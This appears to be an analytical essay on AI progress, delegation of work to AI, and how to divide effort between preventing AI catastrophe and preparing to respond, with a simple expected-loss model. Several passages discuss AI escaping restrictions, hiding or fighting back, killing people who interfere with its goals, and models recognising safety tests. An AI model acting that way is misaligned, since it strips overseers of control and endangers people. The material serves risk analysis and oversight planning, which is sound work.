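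The recent acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up. A few more models would help settle this.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which does reflect the second stage of training. In September 2026, it calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. In November, according to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that progress had sped up on three of them,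 around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth, which showed no speedup, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training.

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks people are misreading the index of AI progress (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it later adopted the same new training methods as OpenAI, not because AI was doing the research. The cause affects how long institutions have to react, because a new training method might speed up progress once, whereas AI that improves AI could keep speeding it up.

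*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI as a researcher. It measures how well a model chooses experiments. The model gets one of eight open-ended AI research problems, decides what to test and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much to run.

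The best models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so they are reaching good results with much less computing. But their final scores have kept improving at the slower rate. The test also supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether the acceleration will reinforce itself, as better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's doubling of speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop this loop almost immediately. Davidson thinks the shortage could still slow the loop later, and that runaway progress is far from inevitable.

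None of these numbers measures how much power AI systems hold. A mediocre model that decides who receives welfare payments can take more control from people than a brilliant one that only answers questions. Faster progress makes it more tempting to hand decisions to AI, and brings forward the day when an AI might be able to stop people from taking them back. How much time is left therefore depends on which decisions people have already handed over, as well as on the pace of progress.

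### What people have handed over

AI companies have handed more of their work to AI than almost anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more code isn't necessarily better code. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a July entry in its *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers get more than twice as much done.

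Claude also does some of the research. In one experiment, Anthropic asked whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

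In another test, Claude models suggested what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's own choice 64 per cent of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. People at their best therefore still seem to have better judgement than the models, which is a good reason to keep them involved.

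These figures measure how much work AI does, not how hard it would be for people to take that work back. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey, but pilots still practise flying by hand. Other details in Anthropic's account are more worrying. People can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it, so another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. One engineer had not written any code for about five months. Another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." If Anthropic switched Claude off, its engineers could probably still program, but they would be responsible for a lot of code that no person had read closely.

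Ordinary users are also handing over tasks. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's competing agent in six weeks. These users needed nobody's permission, and at least for now they can disconnect the agents as quickly as they connected them. Disconnecting would be harder if shops and banks closed the websites and phone lines that people use without an agent.

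The figures for wages are harder to interpret. The International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure excludes what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite.)

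People would expect workers' share of the country's income to fall if AI were replacing them, but AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The share has been drifting down since about 1970, and it falls whenever profits grow faster than wages, whatever the reason. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that growth in output per hour was at the low end of its range over the past two years. That growth would probably be much faster if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale. Employers also still need their staff, since they spend nearly half the country's income on them.

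### Why some responses take days and others take years

In October 2026, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. According to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of a mass attack.

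Governments have moved much more slowly on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of talks, they agreed to start developing international rules. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines* (2026) reports that the US military wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027. That is about a year before the text is due.

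The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress has passed neither measure, but three months is a short time for such a large bill, so this is weak evidence that Congress would never act. The bill does show that a response can be drafted long before enough people agree to it.

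| | PHP flaws | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few developers, then each website | Many governments, including military rivals | Congress and the president |
| What they agree on | Engineers could reproduce the flaws and test the fixes | That there should be rules, but not whether they should bind anyone | Neither the danger nor the remedy |
| Who gains from delay | Mainly attackers | Armies that want the weapons | Companies that want to build more powerful AI |

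The PHP developers had a routine for urgent fixes and did not have to persuade their rivals to accept a loss. Each website could protect itself without waiting for the others. Urgency alone would not have been enough, since many people also consider autonomous weapons urgent.

International agreements can be faster when the conditions are right. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. A few companies made most of those chemicals and could develop substitutes. The most advanced AI is also built by a few companies, but nobody has a substitute that would give them the same profits or give armies the same advantages.

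An AI that broke out of its restrictions inside one company would at first resemble the PHP case. Engineers could act without a treaty, and they would all want the AI back under control. The comparison would fail if the AI hid or fought back. If it spread abroad, people would need to act as quickly as they do for an emergency patch and cooperate as countries do under an arms treaty.

Gradual disempowerment would be much more like the weapons talks. People would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and the people with the most power to stop it would often benefit from it. Slow adoption of AI would allow more years for talks, but even 13 years might be too few.

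AI could make some responses faster. It helped find the PHP flaws, and it could help officials draft laws or check that companies are complying. But some delays would remain. Anthropic points out that AI can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. People who relied on AI for the whole response might act sooner but have less power to change course afterwards, because they would have become more dependent on it.

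Another approach is to slow AI development so that institutions are ready before people lose the power to reverse course. Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits on their models' loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This requires fewer parties to agree than a treaty does. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would not restrict, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress could then jump when the limit was lifted.

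Companies would also have to check that the others were complying. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Countries took decades to develop ways to verify nuclear agreements, and Anthropic doubts that they will have that long to do the same for AI.

### How to tell that the power to reverse course is shrinking

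A city could measure how long its water company would need to restore a basic supply after switching off the AI that ran it, and compare this fallback time with how long people can manage without the service. If the city's stored water lasts three days and staff can take over in one, the city can still stop using the AI safely. If the staff need ten days, it can't switch the AI off without putting lives at risk. If yearly drills showed the fallback time rising from one day to two, the city could train more staff before it passed three.

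Organisations could also record how often people overrule an AI's decisions. That number may fall because the AI is making fewer mistakes or because people have stopped checking. Managers could tell these apart by planting mistakes. If reviewers caught 80 out of 100 planted mistakes one year and 40 the next, their oversight would be getting weaker even if the AI was improving.

For a whole country, useful figures would include how many people are training to do essential work without AI, and how much of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, which would help show whether the government still needs its citizens to work. Researchers could also record what happens when a regulator orders a company to withdraw a profitable AI system. If companies increasingly ignored such orders, or regulators stopped giving them because too much depended on the systems, people would be losing power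 in practice that they still had by law.

Lorica suggests tracking AI's share of the work of developing new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. It would be a bad sign if that share kept growing while monitoring stayed the same. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Another entry in METR's *Notes* adds to the evidence that recent models are getting better at recognising safety tests. Fallback drills avoid that problem because they test what people can do when the AI is off.

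## What the argument implies for dividing effort between prevention and preparation

A city that spends money on fallback drills has less for other things, and officials who plan for emergencies have less time to regulate AI companies. How to divide effort depends on how much each measure would reduce the expected harm. A small model helps show where the two sides disagree.

Let h be the chance that a serious AI failure occurs, and r the chance that people then keep the power to respond. If they keep it, the failure does an amount of harm L, and adaptation removes a share a of that harm. If they lose it for good, the loss is X, which nobody can reduce afterwards. The expected loss, which weights each outcome by its probability, is

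h[r(1 − a)L + (1 − r)X]

Nobody knows the true values, so the following numbers are only illustrative: h = 0.1, r = 0.9, L = 10, a = 0.5 and X = 1000. The expected loss is then

0.1 × [(0.9 × 0.5 × 10) + (0.1 × 1000)] = 0.1 × (4.5 + 100) = 10.45

The terminal outcome has only a 1 per cent chance of happening (0.1 × 0.1), but it accounts for 10 of the 10.45 in expected loss. Perfect adaptation after the event would remove all of L, but this would reduce the expected loss by only 0.45. Halving h would reduce it by about 5.2. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 would reduce it by about 5.0, because it would halve the chance that people lose their power. The reduction is slightly smaller than from halving h because the failures that people recover from still do some harm.

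Reactive adaptation, such as compensating victims or retraining workers, does little to prevent extinction or permanent disempowerment. Preparation that keeps people able to respond can matter about as much as prevention, if Gruetzemacher is right that people can raise r.

Reactive adaptation is still worth having. If X were the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive today, L would be 83 million deaths, and perfect adaptation would save 3.7 million lives on average.

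### How the answer depends on r and X

The table shows what each measure would save under different beliefs about r and X. The other numbers stay the same.

| | Starting numbers | Nobody could respond (r = 0) | Losing power would be only twice as bad as L (X = 20) | People would almost certainly keep power (r = 0.9999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10.45 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Saved by perfect adaptation | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
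| Saved by halving h | 5.2 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Saved by halving the chance of losing power | 5.0 | Not possible | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence is close to the second column of numbers. Their chapter on a conflict with it is titled "We'd Lose", and *Resources for Chapter 6*, in the book's online supplement, calls trying to counter or contain such an AI "a dicey affair". If nothing people do can change r, only prevention helps. This explains why they want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, as their publisher, Penguin, describes their position.

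Sceptics would choose one of the last two columns, where adapting to ordinary harm saves the most. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to the last column. In slides about *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

But sceptics need to be very sure that r is close to 100 per cent. With X at 1000, perfect adaptation saves more than halving h only if r is above about 99.5 per cent. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that r is 99.99 per cent, and thinks it is otherwise 90 per cent. Their average is about 99.5 per cent, so this small doubt makes halving h about as valuable as perfect adaptation. There are serious reasons for doubt. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control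 it without aligning it.

Disagreements about h matter less for how people divide their effort. Someone who put h at 0.001 instead of 0.1 would expect each measure to save a hundredth as much, but would rank the measures in the same order. They might reasonably spend the money on something other than AI.

An r of 0.9 can also describe two different worlds. In one, people have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their power in any serious failure, and preparation might improve those odds. In the other, they would certainly survive nine failures out of ten, but the tenth involves a superintelligence that nobody could stop, so preparation for it would achieve nothing. In this second world, a ban that prevented only superintelligence would leave 90 per cent of serious failures in place, yet it would cut the expected loss from 10.45 to 0.45. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into preparation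 needs to know which failures it would help with, as well as the average r.

The model leaves out gradual disempowerment, because people could lose power that way without any single failure. A 1 per cent chance of this would add 10 to the expected loss, nearly doubling it, and emergency shutdowns would not reduce this risk. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest people should keep their expertise, the right to contest decisions, and infrastructure that does not depend on AI. A government would have to protect these while AI still seemed to be working well.

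### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the problem into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. (Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly, for a society's whole capacity to adapt.) A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the chance of extinction is

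p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that it then kills everyone. If c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.2, for example, p is 1 per cent. That matches the starting numbers of the small model, where c corresponds to h and g × e to 1 − r.

Halving any one of these chances halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times people could halve each chance, rather than how many percentage points they could take off it. In the example, taking ten percentage points off g would cut p by a fifth, while taking ten off e would cut it by half.

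A chance close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid that hit Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and none on containing the impact. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would put both g and e close to 100 per cent for a superintelligence, and could use the same rule to justify spending everything on prevention.

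But if every layer has a decent chance of working, people should usually pay for all three, because each layer gets more expensive to improve. Suppose the first halving of 1 − r costs $1 billion and each further halving costs twice as much as the last, while the first halving of h costs $4 billion. With $3 billion, people should spend everything on preparation and halve 1 − r twice. With $11 billion, they could halve 1 − r three times and h once, which would cut the chance of a terminal outcome to a sixteenth of what it was. Spending on every layer is therefore a better rule for large budgets than for small ones.

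One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. In 2020 nobody knew of an algorithm that could do this, which made it hard to prevent. A single improvement might make the AI far more powerful, leaving few chances to respond, although blocking that improvement would be extremely valuable. Unlike an asteroid, the AI would be trying to reach everyone, so it could anticipate survivors' plans and look for their shelters. A given amount of preparation would therefore probably raise r less against an AI than against a natural disaster.

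The layers can also interfere with each other, which the formula does not capture. Travel restrictions might slow the spread of a pandemic but delay research on a cure. Even a good response plan can fail if it relies on whatever has broken, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

Harm from one disaster can also weaken people's defences against the next. In 1977, a bomb at Gran Canaria's airport diverted flights to the small airport on Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so planes had to taxi on the runway, and two collided in fog, killing 583 people. Similarly, a blackout or financial crisis that people survived could leave them less able to deal with an AI takeover. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, finds it unclear how plausible human-made threats are as causes of extinction, but argues that a civilisation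 that handles smaller catastrophes well would be better able to handle larger ones.

If so, the small model undervalues adaptation to ordinary harm. If perfect adaptation also raised r from 0.90 to 0.91 by leaving society in better shape, it would save 1.45 instead of 0.45. That is still much less than halving h would save, but it would triple the value of measures that governments have other good reasons to take.

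### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The model treats prevention as a single decision, but people can also delay a risky step and learn more before taking it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it to show why delay can be worth some sacrifice when a choice cannot be undone.

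Fisher (1997) sets out a simple two-period version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Developing the land in the first period can't be undone in the second, while preserving it lets the decision-maker learn what the land is worth before choosing again.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. In this invented example, the dam would be worth 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. The untouched valley would be worth nothing in the first period and either 0 or 16 in the second, with equal chances. The valley's average value in the second period is 8, so a government that looked only at averages would build at once and expect a total of 12. If it waited, it would lose the 2, but it could build the dam if the valley turned out to be worthless and keep the valley if it turned out to be worth 16. It would then get 10 or 16, an average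 of 13, so waiting would be better.

The option value here is 3, which is the average result of choosing after learning (13) minus the best result the government could expect if it waited but learned nothing (10). Option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and the chance to learn more, as the OECD explains. It can never be negative, and it does not depend on disliking risk. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth 10, and the government should build the dam.

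Building an AI that could take over would be an extreme case of an irreversible choice. If people delayed it, they would miss whatever good it might have done in the meantime, such as curing diseases, but they could still build it later if they learned how to make it safe. If they built it now and it took over, they could not go back and delay it.

How much they would learn is less clear. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original analysis assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. People might learn about AI that way, for example by studying existing models. But Barak and Collier expect them to learn a lot from building slightly more capable models, which a complete halt would prevent. This is a reason to keep building systems that are clearly too weak to take over, if developers can tell which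 those are, but a poor reason to build one that might succeed, since nobody could use the lessons if it did.

People also use option value to argue against acting early. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* argues that lawmakers should keep their options open until they understand what needs regulating, and that detecting existential risks is more important than preventing them. Waiting is reasonable for minor harms, because a bad law does harm too and can be hard to repeal. But a legislature can still repeal it, whereas extinction is permanent. Detection would be enough only if people kept the power to act on what they detected.

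Rivalry can destroy the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. They start to race once the prize passes a certain value, but building the AI is worth the risk of ruin only above a second, higher value. The paper calls the range between the two the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the second value but not the first. A company that held back could still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused it. In the small model, a larger X makes prevention more urgent for humanity but gives a racing company no extra reason to stop. Companies might all be better off waiting, yet need a binding agreement before any of them would do so.

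### Could preparation make people careless?

Some people worry that preparation would make companies and voters complacent. If governments could shut down a rogue AI and keep everyone fed during the shutdown, companies might take more risks and voters might care less about preventing a failure.

Climate advocates once had a similar worry. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, recalls that adaptation was nearly taboo because people equated it with giving up. In 1992, Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness" and an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation came late to many of the places that needed it most. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance.

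According to the essay, the choice between adaptation and prevention is a false one, and AI safety researchers should avoid making the same mistake. The essay offers no evidence on whether more adaptation would have weakened efforts to cut emissions. Global emissions rose a great deal between 1992 and 2008, so neglecting adaptation was not enough to make prevention succeed. But emissions might have risen faster if adaptation had made people feel safer. Gore's complaint about reacting in time is still a good objection to relying on reactive adaptation against AI, but it is a much weaker objection to preparing in advance.

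Other fields have better evidence that protection can change behaviour. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's finding in 1975 that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelts became mandatory, which partly offset the benefit. Later researchers found more aggressive play in youth ice hockey where helmets were mandatory. Insurance can have a similar effect, because insurers cannot fully observe how careful their customers are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about insuring advanced AI, cites strong evidence of this from car insurance.

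In the small model, carelessness by companies would have to nearly double the chance of a serious failure to cancel the gain from preparation, which is a much larger effect than a partial offset. With r at 0.95, the expected loss is 54.75 times h, so preparation would be worthwhile unless h rose from 0.1 to about 0.19. If companies became 20 per cent more likely to cause a serious failure, preparation would still cut the expected loss from 10.45 to about 6.6.

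If preparation raised r only to 0.91, a smaller rise in h, to about 0.11, would cancel the gain. Preparation that reassured people but didn't work would be worse than none. If h rose to 0.12 while r stayed at 0.9, the expected loss would increase to about 12.5. A government should therefore test a shutdown plan before telling anyone that it makes AI safer, and publish the results of any tests the plan fails.

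People are also more likely to become complacent about a risk when others will have to repair the damage. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a small version of this in software that automatically reverses AI agents' mistakes. Developers can let their agents guess and fail more often, while others deal with the constant repairs. The paper proposes lowering an agent's lasting reputation score each time it causes a reversal.

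Governments could apply the same idea to AI companies by charging them for any emergency response they cause and restricting their next training run. These penalties would have to apply to near misses, because they could not be enforced after an extinction. Preparation might have the opposite effect on an AI, if Gruetzemacher is right that a credible shutdown plan would deter it from attempting a takeover.

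### A ban, preparation, or both

Krueger, who considers other work on resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct, wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. His demand makes more sense if the aim is to bring the risk down to an acceptable level and not just to reduce it. With the starting numbers, the chance of a terminal outcome is 1 per cent. Suppose people would accept no more than 0.1 per cent. Preparation alone would then have to raise r to 0.99, which seems extremely difficult against a capable AI. If preparation could raise r only to 0.95, people would still have to cut h from 0.1 to 0.02, and modest safety rules might not achieve that.

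Bernardi and colleagues recommend both prevention and preparation. Their main objection to relying on prevention is that training gets cheaper, and this also applies to a ban. If the cost of training a model to a given capability fell tenfold every two years, as it apparently did for GPT-3, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. A ban might slow this fall by stopping some of the research that makes training cheaper, but probably would not stop it altogether.

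Bernardi and colleagues think governments might find it easier to regulate only the most capable models at any given time than every model above a fixed level of capability. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but the rules would stop covering older models even if they were still dangerous, so society would have to adapt to them. They also recommend limiting access to new models to gain time for adaptation. Companies would release models in stages, and governments would give defenders access to advanced AI that can find and fix security flaws before attackers have anything as good.

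Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), are more critical of bans. They consider attempts to stop AI from spreading brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They also warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into drastic measures that cost more and work less well. This reverses the worry about complacency, since it implies that too little preparation leads to panic. Their argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and other misuse, where many partial defences can add up, but less so for a superintelligence that could get through all of them. In that case, a single chokepoint might be the best defence available.

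Some people who take the danger seriously still prioritize preparation. Another respondent to the survey that Krueger answered, in *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI-augmented minds*, recommends keeping wide margins of error and building adaptive capacity, because experts have been badly wrong before. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms, and in the same year Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. But wide margins of error also support a ban, since h might be much higher than people think.

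In the small model, combining prevention and preparation is better than doing either alone. Halving h and raising r to 0.95 would cut the expected loss from 10.45 to about 2.7. Each measure saves less once the other is in place. Someone could therefore reasonably neglect preparation if they were sure that a ban would work, but governments have not agreed to a ban and could not easily verify one.

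Prevention and preparation would compete most for political attention. Krueger might worry that leaders would fund some food reserves and declare the problem solved. The best way to avoid this would be to judge preparation by whether people can still switch AI systems off in drills, and to keep pressing for limits on AI development whatever the results. If governments agreed to a ban, they could use the time to harden power stations and train people to run essential services without AI. If the ban collapsed after three years, people would have to rely on whatever they had finished by then.
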